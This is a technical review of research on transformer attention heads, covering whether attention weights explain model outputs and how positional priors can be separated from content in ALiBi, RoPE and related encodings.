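Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, concluded that some heads in BERT and RoBERTa track individual syntactic relations, but none parses whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

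Beating a baseline does not show that the model uses a head. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026), disrupting heads that link subjects and verbs affected grammatical predictions only marginally more than disrupting random heads, though the effect on the whole next-word distribution was significantly larger. Other parts of the network evidently carry the same information. There is also evidence that models do use such heads. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) amplified three heads in Pythia 1B, and accuracy improved or held steady on sentences such as questions, where a phrase appears far from its usual position.

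Some current labelling uses a weaker control than the one from 2019. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) assigns a head to a class, such as "previous-token" or "induction", if the head gives the target at least 30 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. That threshold is a weight of 0.03 in a 1,000-token text and nearly 0.5 in a 64-token text, so a head can gain or lose its label when the length of the text changes.

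### Sorting heads by symmetry

In *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) proposes a test that needs no list of target tokens. If attention depends only on distance, shifting the rows and columns of the map together by the same number of places leaves it unchanged. Thornton averages a head's maps over a few texts, measures how much all such shifts change the result, and divides by the same measure for a random matrix. Tokens shifted off one end return at the other. Thornton classes heads that score below 0.5 as positional and those above 0.9 as content heads.

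In the smallest GPT-2, 7 of the 144 heads were positional, 124 were content heads and 13 fell in between. With other sets of texts, only three to five heads counted as positional, because some are close to the threshold. Replacing the attention of the six strongest positional heads with a fixed pattern raised perplexity by 0.3%, and replacing the seventh as well brought the increase to 2.5%. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing the attention of ten positional heads left perplexity practically unchanged, while doing the same to ten content heads raised it by 12.8%.

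So the test finds heads that a fixed pattern can replace on ordinary text. But with every set of texts, the strongest positional head in GPT-2 is 0.1, a duplicate-token head. This is probably because a token always matches itself, so a head that matches tokens attends to the current one when there is no repeat to find. Averaging its attention over a few short texts then gives a clean diagonal at distance zero. The head still matters when there is a repeat. In the Mary and John circuit, with the two other duplicate-token heads already removed, removing 0.1 cut the model's preference for the right name from 1.90 to 0.60.

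The label "content" can be just as misleading. When Thornton replaced the attention of seven content heads with each head's own average map, kept the same for every text, perplexity didn't rise (a ratio of 0.998). A head whose attention can stay the same on every text isn't contributing much through content. Many of these heads may be attention sinks, which fail the shift test because they attend to a fixed position rather than a fixed distance.

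| Head | Positional kernel | *Interpretability in the Wild* | Balogh | Thornton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Slow decay | Duplicate-token | Membership test | Positional |
| 0.5 | Nearly uniform | – | Membership test | Positional |
| 0.10 | Slow decay | Fuzzy duplicate-token | – | Content |

The labels conflict less than they seem to, because each describes the head on a different kind of text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) uses the opposite baseline, the average attention between each pair of token types regardless of position. The heads that depart most from this baseline include positional heads as well as known in-context learning heads, so a large departure doesn't prove that a head is responding to meaning.

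### Heads that outgrow their names

Anthropic's researchers found the same problem in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for browsing a head's attention across a broad range of text. Several heads turned out not to match the names that earlier, narrower studies had suggested.

One head was known for measuring line width, which it does by attending from each line break to the previous one. On broader text, it also connects the pieces of split words and years, attending from "ability" to "interpret" and from "776" to "1" in 1776. In both cases the attended token is one place back, so an average by distance could make this look like a previous-token head. The label "years" was also too broad, because when the researchers tried one year after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.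 No example had revealed this limit.

Another head was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples contained a multiple-choice question. It seems to identify which earlier item the model is about to mention. Luger and colleagues think this is a single general behaviour but aren't sure, partly because they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

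The hardest case was a head that attends from a country to things that don't belong with it. In 185 sentences listing four of a country's cities and one foreign city, it favoured the foreign city 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", which the attention map alone doesn't show, and the later head was responding to that information. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

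## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

To explain an output with an attention map, one has to assume that the weights show which tokens the information came from, that tokens with more weight had more influence on the output, and that they had this influence because their content was relevant. If these assumptions hold, a high weight from "barks" to "dog" is evidence that the model linked the verb to its subject.

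Researchers have disputed these assumptions since 2019. The dispute is mainly about faithful explanations, which describe what caused the model's output. A plausible explanation only has to make sense to a reader, whether or not the model worked that way.

### The 2019 exchange

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly tested recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Its main model read a text in both directions and produced a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer then weighted the hidden states, and the model predicted from the weighted sum. The tasks were text classification, language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and question answering.

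They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word. Another is leave-one-out, the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. The table gives the agreement as Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Where it gives two figures, there is one for each class.

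| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model | Gradient, word-by-word model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. The gradient and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other more closely than attention agreed with either.

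Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the prediction. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste". Moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction, though the two words can't both have been responsible for it. But in some cases, such as hospital records that the model classed as diabetic, a few telltale words mattered so much that moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

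Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that "existence does not entail exclusivity". The original weights can still explain a prediction even if other weights would produce it too. They also pointed out that the search for alternative weights had few constraints. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the prediction is a single number. If the weights only have to sum to 1 and produce that number, 177 of them are still free to vary, so it would be surprising if no alternatives existed. The search also constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, and no trained model had produced them.

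They proposed four stricter tests and ran them on recurrent models for two-way classification. In the simplest, they gave every word the same attention weight. This lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. They dropped both datasets because attention can't explain much in a model that does nearly as well without it. In another test, they trained eight models from different random starting weights to see how much attention varies from that change alone. It varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less surprising.

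The toughest test was to train a complete rival model that matched the original's predictions while attending differently. For each text, training minimized

$$\text{difference in prediction} - \lambda \cdot \text{difference in attention}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how hard training pushes the attention away. Such models exist. On IMDb, a rival scored 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention differed by 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore confirmed that very different attention can accompany the same predictions, though they found that the original search had exaggerated how easily this happens.

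The remaining test uses each model's attention weights in a simpler model that processes every word separately. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help the simpler model too. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
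| Ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights were the best or nearly the best guide on every dataset, so normal training tends to put attention on informative words. But the IMDb column also supports Jain and Wallace. The rival model classified reviews as well as the original, yet its weights were less useful than uniform weights to a model that processes words one at a time. A model can evidently predict well while attending to words that carry little information on their own, so good predictions don't guarantee that its attention map shows which words mattered.

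The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention as a plausible explanation but warned against treating it as the only faithful one. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that one prediction might have several plausible explanations.

It is also unclear how far the rival-model result extends beyond classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same kind of training on question answering and language inference, but the training failed to produce different attention. Attention may have less room to vary in those tasks because the answer depends on particular words.

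### Do the weights show where information comes from?

The rival model works because hidden states mix information from many words. Suppose a network processes a bad review and stores "negative" in every hidden state. Any set of weights then gives the same prediction, so a high weight on "was" is not evidence that the word affected the prediction. Jain and Wallace explain the low agreement in recurrent models the same way. Agreement with the gradient was much higher in the word-by-word model, where each hidden state contains only its own word.

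*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) tested a remedy by training recurrent models to keep each hidden state close to its own word. After this training, shuffling the attention weights on sentences from film reviews lowered performance by 18.0 points instead of 5.0, while performance with the original weights hardly changed. Alternative weights that gave the same predictions were also generally harder to find.

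Transformers have the same problem from the second layer onward, because by then each token's vector holds information from other tokens. An example is the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that got its information about Zambia by attending to an unrelated "a".

By definition, an attention weight shows which position a head draws on, but it shows which word the information came from only if the vector at that position still mostly represents that word.

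### Does more weight mean more influence?

A high attention weight on a token whose value vector is near zero, as in an attention sink, adds almost nothing to the head's output. The token's influence on the model's final output also depends on how later layers use the head's output.

Early experiments gave mixed results. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect, while removing tokens with little attention was sometimes catastrophic. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes the same study more mildly, saying that attention weights did predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but gradients predicted it better.

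A more direct test is to change where a model attends and see whether its behavior changes. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) did this in four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a bonus of up to 2 to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all heads and layers. They hypothesized that these tokens help models carry context forward, so extra attention to them should improve predictions that depend on earlier text.

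The bonus did not significantly help GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model. In OPT-1.3B, predictions improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and worsened by 0.3 points at 40 to 90. The larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 points, but Dangal and Shakya ran that experiment only twice. They conclude that average attention describes a computation without controlling it, and that these tokens help through the information stored in their vectors.

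The intervention is weaker evidence than it first appears. The reported increase of 16 to 24% is relative, from an average weight of about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014, and they checked it only at a distance of five tokens. It is also oddly small. If the boosted tokens already hold a share $F$ of a query's attention, a bonus of 2 multiplies their weights by

$$\frac{e^2}{1+(e^2-1)F}$$

With $F = 0.3$, the weights would rise by a factor of 2.5. An increase of 16 to 24% fits only if $F$ is around 0.8, so either these tokens already had most of the attention, or the measurement missed part of the shift. Also, if weight brings influence, shifting the weights should change the output, but not necessarily improve it. Attention might have had plenty of influence but been on the wrong tokens.

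Dangal and Shakya also compared how quickly attention fades with distance and how well models retrieve facts. Each prompt contained four facts with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and the smaller Llama model 58.5%. Attention fades faster in the Llama model, so its worse result is what one would expect if fading attention hurt retrieval, although the paper presents it as the opposite. Both models did better at longer distances, which does count against that view, but longer distances also meant more space between the facts.

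### Attention compared with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, asked whether an attention-based explanation is any better than picking words at random. They took seven language models and four English tasks, and kept only the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest. Suppose a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain. With no text at all it gives 0.50, so the two words preserve

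$$\frac{0.72-0.50}{0.78-0.50} = 0.79$$

of the signal. The researchers computed the same figure for 50 random sets of equally many tokens. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats, so 50% is what guessing would achieve.

When they deleted the remaining tokens, attention won about 64% of comparisons on average and gradients about 55%. Explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Only 4 of those 18 used attention, while 14 used gradients, which often highlighted unimportant words at the start of a sentence. Gradients are therefore a doubtful standard for judging attention in these models, although Jain and Wallace had used them as one of their two measures. (They did say that such measures weren't ground truth.)

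The results also depend on how one removes the other tokens. For one Llama model on language inference, attention's win rate was 86.4% when those tokens were deleted but 42.6% when random tokens from other texts replaced them. Switching methods moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold the researchers use for positive evidence. Deleting most of a text leaves an input unlike anything the model has seen, and replacing the tokens can introduce misleading words. The evidence is better where both methods agree, as for Qwen on the same task (about 77% with either).

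These win rates don't depend on whether an explanation looks sensible. On language inference, they had almost no correlation with how well the highlighted words matched the words people had marked as important.

### Learning which heads to trust

Most studies of attention in transformers average the weights over heads, or pick one head. An average treats an idle head with 90% of its attention on the first token the same as a head that copies the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry instead learn how far to trust each head. The attribution score of a source $s$, which can be a token or a whole sentence, is

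$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives the source while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient.

To find the coefficients, they hide random halves of the input from the model and record how the probability of its original answer changes. They then adjust $\theta$ to maximize the correlation between those probabilities and the summed scores of the visible sources. This takes 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or roughly 64,000 runs of the model. After training, explaining a new answer takes less time than running the model once more.

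The method predicted the effect of removing text much better than averaged attention or gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model, it did about as well as methods that perform dozens of removals for every new example. In one example, the model reads a football report and names a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attends to the relevant distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards. Averaging all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

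This is the best evidence that attention weights carry information about influence. The coefficients also worked almost as well when the researchers learned them from a general collection of instructions instead of the specific task, so they seem to reflect differences between heads that persist across tasks. The evidence supports a modified version of the claim, that more weight means more influence in some heads. Finding out which heads requires removal experiments, because a raw attention map doesn't include that information.

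### Replacing attention with a constant

If attention weights explain why a model gives different answers on two texts, they ought to differ between the texts in ways that matter to the answers. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this by removing those differences. For each head in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, they averaged the attention maps over many texts and used the average for every input. The weights therefore no longer depended on the text, though the values still did. They froze each model's parameters and trained a small classifier on its output vectors.

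Fixing every head in this way reduced performance by an average of only 8%. Fixing only the half that relied least on the text caused hardly any loss, and some models even improved slightly. About 90% of the fixed maps had a diagonal pattern, and about 40% put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the start and end of a sentence. Maps averaged over one dataset worked about equally well on others, so they mostly don't capture the subject matter of a particular task.

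But the 8% figure needs a second baseline, because some of these tasks hardly require attention. The table gives the scores of the smaller RoBERTa model, including a version in which attention contributes nothing. The last column shows the share of attention's benefit that the fixed maps preserve, calculated from the rounded scores.

| Task | Normal attention | Fixed average maps | No attention | Benefit preserved |
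|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Language inference | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

Finding names and labelling parts of speech depend mostly on neighbouring words, which a fixed pattern supplies. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires comparing particular words that may be far apart, and the fixed maps preserve only a quarter of the benefit on that task. A generic pattern that fades with distance did much worse than the averaged maps on most tasks, so the heads' own positional patterns are useful.

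Two further results limit the conclusion. Models that performed better to begin with lost more performance when their attention was fixed. Performance also fell much more on predicting masked words, the task these models were trained on, where log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 from a starting value of about 2. Hassid and colleagues attribute this larger drop to the models' specialization in that task, because log perplexity rose by only 0.44 for ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task. But ELECTRA also started from a much worse score, so it had less room to get worse.

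### Fixed and random attention in language models

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) extended the test to causal language models in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* They paused training halfway and found the quarter of heads whose attention maps varied least between texts. They replaced each of these maps with a fixed pattern built from one number per absolute position and one per distance, then continued training. Final perplexity was 0.77% higher in a model with 124 million parameters and 0.51% higher in one with a billion. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer instead nearly doubled the increase.

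So a quarter of the heads can work with purely positional weights with little loss in performance, but they may not have been purely positional before. The experiment mainly measures what a model can learn to do without, because the model had half its training left to adapt. At this replacement rate, even patterns with random preferences did only slightly worse than the fitted ones. The selection also favoured heads that spread their attention widely, whose maps vary little between texts partly because every weight is small.

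*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) tests separately whether attention scores need to be learned and whether they need to depend on the text. In one design, the query and key matrices kept their random starting values, but the scores still depended on the token vectors. This model modelled language nearly as well as an ordinary transformer and formed induction heads, presumably because its trainable parts learned to produce vectors that the random matrices could match. In another design, the attention weights were random and the same for every text, and performance was notably worse. Language models therefore seem to need attention that depends on the text more than they need trained query and key matrices.

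Models come to depend on text-specific attention during training. Adler and colleagues replaced all heads in Pythia models of three sizes with their average attention between types of token. These averages still reflect content, but nothing specific to the individual text. Early in training, the replacement left the loss on real text unchanged, but from around when induction heads appear, it did increasing damage. An attention map from an early checkpoint can therefore look detailed without showing any computation specific to the text.

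Whether attention weights help explain a model's output depends on the head. If a fixed attention map can replace a head's own without changing the output, variation in that head's attention between texts can't explain why the outputs differ. The head's value vectors may still matter a great deal, as they do in a previous-token head.

### Influence without relevance

Even if the weights correctly show where the information came from and how much influence it had, they don't show that the token's content attracted the attention. In the earlier example, the positional and symbolic heads both gave "dog" a weight of 0.67 in "The dog barks". If we mask out "dog", both give "The" 0.27 and "barks" 0.73. With the same value vectors, the two heads therefore have identical outputs before and after masking, and "dog" has the same influence in both, although only the symbolic head attends to it because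 it is the word "dog".

When attention reflects a positional prior, a token's influence on the output therefore doesn't show that the token is relevant, even if the rest of the argument holds. Better measures of influence don't solve this problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues train their coefficients to predict how the output changes when text is removed, so a head that always attends to recent tokens can get a high coefficient if recent tokens affect the answer. Basu and Chakraborty don't match their random sets for position either. If the important words tend to come late in a text, an explanation that always highlights the last fifth would beat random sets even though it ignores the words themselves. Comparing it with other words at the same positions, much as the early BERT studies compared heads with fixed offsets, would reveal this.

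Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, provide direct evidence that position distorts explanations. They gave five models two passages with conflicting false answers. In one example, the first passage places a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara and the second places it in Calgary. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the first passage, so a good explanation should highlight words from that passage.

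They tested two explanations based on attention. The first shows the weights of the last-layer head that contributes most to the answer, and the second searches all layers for the head that most favours the chosen answer over its rival. They compared these with integrated gradients, a refined gradient method, and with replacing one token at a time. The search over all layers worked best overall. Its five highest scores per passage removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used, compared with 17.9% for replacing tokens. The last-layer head and the gradients left most of the uncertainty in place, although both did well on standard tests of faithfulness.

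With long passages, both attention methods tended to favour the earlier passage even when the answer came from the later one. Gradients and token replacement had the opposite bias. Both biases remained when the researchers swapped the passages, so the passages' content can't explain them. Since the two groups of methods erred in opposite directions on the same answers, at least one group must have misrepresented what the models used. Sun and colleagues don't know whether the biases come from the models or from the methods. A positional prior in the selected heads would explain the attention methods' preference, but nobody has measured it.

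Position is often a good reason to attend to a token. Nearby words are usually relevant, which is why fixed maps work so well for finding names, and the counting heads described earlier solve their task by position alone. But a faithful explanation then has to mention position. For a previous-token head, it would be that the model used whatever stood one place back, which happened to be "dog". Saying only that the model used "dog" would lead to different predictions about texts the model hasn't seen, such as "The dog by the gates barks".

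## Splitting an attention score into position and content

Suppose an ALiBi head with a slope of 0.5 processes the sentence "The dog by the old stone gates of the farm barks". At "barks", the content term is 4 for "dog", nine tokens back, and 1 for "farm", one token back, and the other words score too low to matter. The distance penalty subtracts 4.5 from the score for "dog" and 0.5 from the score for "farm", so "farm" has the higher score and gets 73% of the attention. On the attention map this looks like a previous-token head, although the content term strongly favours the verb's subject.

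Whether one can recover that preference depends on how the model encodes position.

### An exact split for ALiBi and T5

Like the attention of GPT-2's first layer, attention in ALiBi and T5 splits into a positional prior times a content factor, but here the split is exact. With $c_{ij}$ for the content term and $m$ for the slope,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\pi_{ij}\,e^{c_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i}\pi_{il}\,e^{c_{il}}}, \qquad \pi_{ij} = \frac{e^{-m(i-j)}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{-m(i-l)}}$$

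For T5, the learned bias for each distance replaces $-m(i-j)$. Dividing the attention weights by the prior removes the effect of position:

| | "farm" (1 back) | "dog" (9 back) |
|---|---|---|
| Content term | 1 | 4 |
| Attention score | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| Attention weight | 73% | 27% |
| Weight from position alone | 98% | 2% |
| Weight from content alone | 5% | 95% |
| Attention weight divided by prior | 0.74 | 14.95 |

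The last row favours "dog" by a factor of 20, which is $e^3$ and so matches the 3-point difference in content exactly.

The factor of 20 describes what the head would do if both words were equally far back. The corrected figures don't replace the uncorrected ones, because most of the head's output did come from "farm". The division fails in steep heads at long distances, where the attention weight has rounded to zero and no longer contains any information about content.

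Litman and Guo (2026), in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, reach the same formula from an optimization problem. Among all ways of distributing a query's attention, the softmax picks the weights $p$ that minimize

$$-\sum_j p_j c_{ij} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ departs from the prior. Attention is then a compromise between high content scores and staying close to the prior. This restates the softmax and is no evidence about what any model has learned, but it leads to a useful bound. If the content terms in a row differ by at most $\omega$, then

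$$\pi_{ij}\,e^{-\omega} \le a_{ij} \le \pi_{ij}\,e^{\omega}$$

In the example, $\omega$ is 3, so "dog" could get at most 36% of the attention. If the content terms differed by only 0.1, every weight would be within about 10% of the prior, and the row would be nearly the same for any text.

### Four terms for absolute position vectors

When a model adds position vectors to its token vectors, a first-layer score expands into four terms. The table shows how each behaves.

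| Query part | Key part | Same for every text? | Follows the earlier tokens if they are shuffled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Content | No | Yes |
| Content | Position | No | No |
| Position | Content | No | Yes |
| Position | Position | Yes | No |

Only the last term belongs to the positional prior. The second is harder to classify. It is positional by the shuffling test, because it doesn't depend on which earlier token is in which position, but it changes with the current word, much as the counting heads attend further back for a 3 than for a 2.

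If the two mixed terms are small, the split is nearly as clean as ALiBi's. In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) plotted all four terms for a trained BERT and found that the mixed ones looked uniform across positions. They see little reason for a word to prefer an absolute position, especially in BERT, whose training inputs join sentences from different places. The plots cover a batch of sentences, though, so averaging could hide the preferences of particular words. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) argues similarly that in image models the mixed terms should be smaller on average than the purely positional one. But large values that cancel could also produce a small average.

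Ke and colleagues then built a model without the mixed terms. Their design, TUPE, keeps position vectors out of the input and gives them their own matrices $U_Q$ and $U_K$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{2d_h}} + \frac{(U_Q p_i)\cdot(U_K p_j)}{\sqrt{2d_h}}$$

The positional term is the same in every layer because all layers share $U_Q$ and $U_K$. TUPE averaged 84.47 on a set of language tasks, compared with 82.96 for BERT. More than half of that gain came from one of the nine scores, which measures how well a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. That score rose from 55.2 to 63.1. TUPE also treats the marker at the start of the text differently from BERT, so the gain isn't due to the missing terms alone.

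### RoPE multiplies instead of adding

Gu and colleagues describe RoPE as multiplying every query-key interaction by a factor that depends on distance, so a RoPE score has no separate positional term.

A single pair of entries shows why this rules out an additive split. Suppose the pair turns by 1 radian per token, and two words have the same vector lengths but different starting angles, so that their scores at distance $d$ are $4\cos(d)$ and $4\cos(d-2)$. Both words score 2.2 at one token back, but at two tokens back the first scores -1.7 and the second 4.0. The extra token of distance lowers one score by 3.8 and raises the other by 1.8, and no distance bonus common to all words could produce both changes. *LLM Biases* (2026) points out that RoPE can still treat identical keys differently at different distances, so positional bias exists, but it needn't favour near or distant tokens in general.

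Several approximate splits are available. One separates the average query $m_Q$ and the average key $m_K$ from what is particular to each token, written $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_j$. With $R$ for the rotation over the distance between the tokens,

$$\sqrt{d_h}\,s_{ij} = m_Q\cdot R\,m_K + m_Q\cdot R\,\tilde k_j + \tilde q_i\cdot R\,m_K + \tilde q_i\cdot R\,\tilde k_j$$

The first term depends only on distance, but the other three also change with distance. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves, for a simplified head, that the first term is the average score at each distance when the two tokens are independent. Neighbouring words in real text aren't independent, so their average score also includes some content. Even a correct average score doesn't give the average attention weight, because the softmax exponentiates the scores before the weights are averaged.

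Another approach takes the score at distance zero as the reference. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) writes the matrix that compares two token vectors as a static part plus a remainder that varies with distance:

$$W_Q^{\top} R_{\Delta} W_K = W_Q^{\top} W_K + P(\Delta)$$

The paper's measure $\rho$ is the size of the remainder relative to the static part, over a chosen range of distances. If $\rho$ is zero, position does not affect any score in that range, whatever the input. A high $\rho$ shows only that position could affect the head's scores, because the effect of $P(\Delta)$ also depends on the token vectors and may be small.

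The most natural split is by frequency, since the slowest pairs respond almost only to content. But the faster pairs contribute a positional prior only if queries and keys are nearly the same for all tokens, which *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* found to be the case in diagonal heads.

Designs that rotate only some entries of the queries and keys, such as the DeepSeek version that *Tucker Attention* (2026) describes, partly separate position from content. The unrotated part of the score contains no explicit position, but the rotated part still mixes position with content.

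Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, remove the tokens' influence on the angle. In their encoding, PoPE, each entry $r$ contributes

$$\mu_{q,r}\,\mu_{k,r}\cos\big((i-j)\theta_r - \delta_r\big)$$

The tokens determine the positive strengths $\mu$, while the offset $\delta_r$ is learned and the same for all tokens. Content can change how much a frequency contributes, but not the distance at which that contribution peaks.

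They tested this by asking small models for the letter a given number of places to the left or right of another letter. Models using PoPE got 94.8% right, and those using RoPE got 11.2%. The gain was much smaller on ordinary web text, where PoPE lowered perplexity from 15.85 to 15.45 in the largest model, which had 774 million parameters. Mixing content with position evidently hurts performance when a task requires exact control of both, but predicting text seldom requires that control.

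### Why even an exact split can mislead

Only differences between scores affect the attention weights, so a content term of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with others, such as the one for "farm", which is 3 points away from the one for "dog". For the same reason, we can't tell from the weights whether a head penalizes distance or, as in BLOOM's version of ALiBi, adds more to the scores of later positions.

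A more serious problem is that the content term can itself depend on position. Suppose training has given the head in the example a content term that rises by 0.25 for every step back, whatever the word. Then 2.25 of the 4 points for "dog" come from its distance and 1.75 from the word, while "farm" gets 0.25 from distance and 0.75 from the word. The head's effective slope is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The attention map is the same, but at equal distance the head now favours "dog" over "farm" by a factor of 2.7, not 20. The first-token heads in BLOOM are probably a real case, since their learned content terms must cancel a built-in distance penalty for them to attend to the start of the text.

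A content term can do this because token vectors pick up positional information as they pass through the network. Splitting each vector into a content part and a position part is therefore a way to analyse the network rather than a description of how it stores information, and Gu and colleagues present it that way.

They also tested through how many layers position vectors remain useful. In a model with absolute position embeddings, subtracting those vectors from the token vectors reduced accuracy more than subtracting random vectors of the same length, in layer after layer. In a model that combined absolute position embeddings with RoPE, the difference disappeared after the second layer. A split that works in the first layer may therefore fail a few layers later because the position vectors are no longer useful there.

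Keeping position and content in separate vectors doesn't fully separate their effects on the attention score. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* describes a six-layer encoder in which every token has a semantic vector and a positional one. The score is the sum of a semantic match, an absolute-position match, and a learned distance bias. The researchers trained probes to predict how far along its sentence each token was. The probes explained up to 76% of the variance from the semantic vectors, but only about 6% from the positional vectors. Some of the positional information in the semantic vectors is ordinary content, because a full stop shows that a sentence is ending. Still, a head that compares only the "semantic" vectors could learn to attend to the start of a sentence.

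### GOAT: a prior with its own parameters

Litman and Guo propose an architecture, GOAT, that keeps the additive form but learns the shape of the prior. Each score is a content term plus

$$K_{ij} = \sum_{r}\big[\alpha_r\cos(\omega_r(i-j)) + \beta_r\sin(\omega_r(i-j))\big] + u(j)$$

The frequencies $\omega_r$ are fixed, but each head learns the coefficients $\alpha_r$ and $\beta_r$. The sum can take many shapes as a function of distance, including one that peaks one token back. The function $u(j)$ adds a bonus for position $j$ that is the same for all queries. It includes a linear term, which acts like an ALiBi slope, and an optional bonus for the first token.

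To compute this without slowing attention down, every head reserves some entries of its queries and keys for position. For each frequency, the key holds $\cos(\omega_r j)$ and $\sin(\omega_r j)$, and the query holds a matching combination, so their ordinary dot product gives the two terms in brackets. Litman and Guo prove that any bounded distance curve that can be represented with a fixed number of such entries must have this form.

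In a toy task, each token was a copy of the first token, a copy of the previous token, or noise. The learned $u(j)$ peaked at the first position and the distance curve peaked one token back, so the prior's parameters reflected the structure of the task. In a 125-million-parameter language model, $u(j)$ again spiked sharply at the first token. This spike is an attention sink, which ordinary models encode less visibly in their queries and keys. Litman and Guo say that an ordinary model has to give the sink an unusually long key vector, but in Llama 3 8B the sink's key is short.

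The 125-million-parameter model's perplexity was 1.55 points lower than ALiBi's at the training length. The next table compares GOAT with RoPE in models of 1.23 billion parameters, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Text length | RoPE perplexity | GOAT perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.82 | 20.75 |
| 4,000 | 28.53 | 21.04 |
| 8,000 | 89.45 | 22.69 |
| 16,000 | 417.43 | 24.77 |

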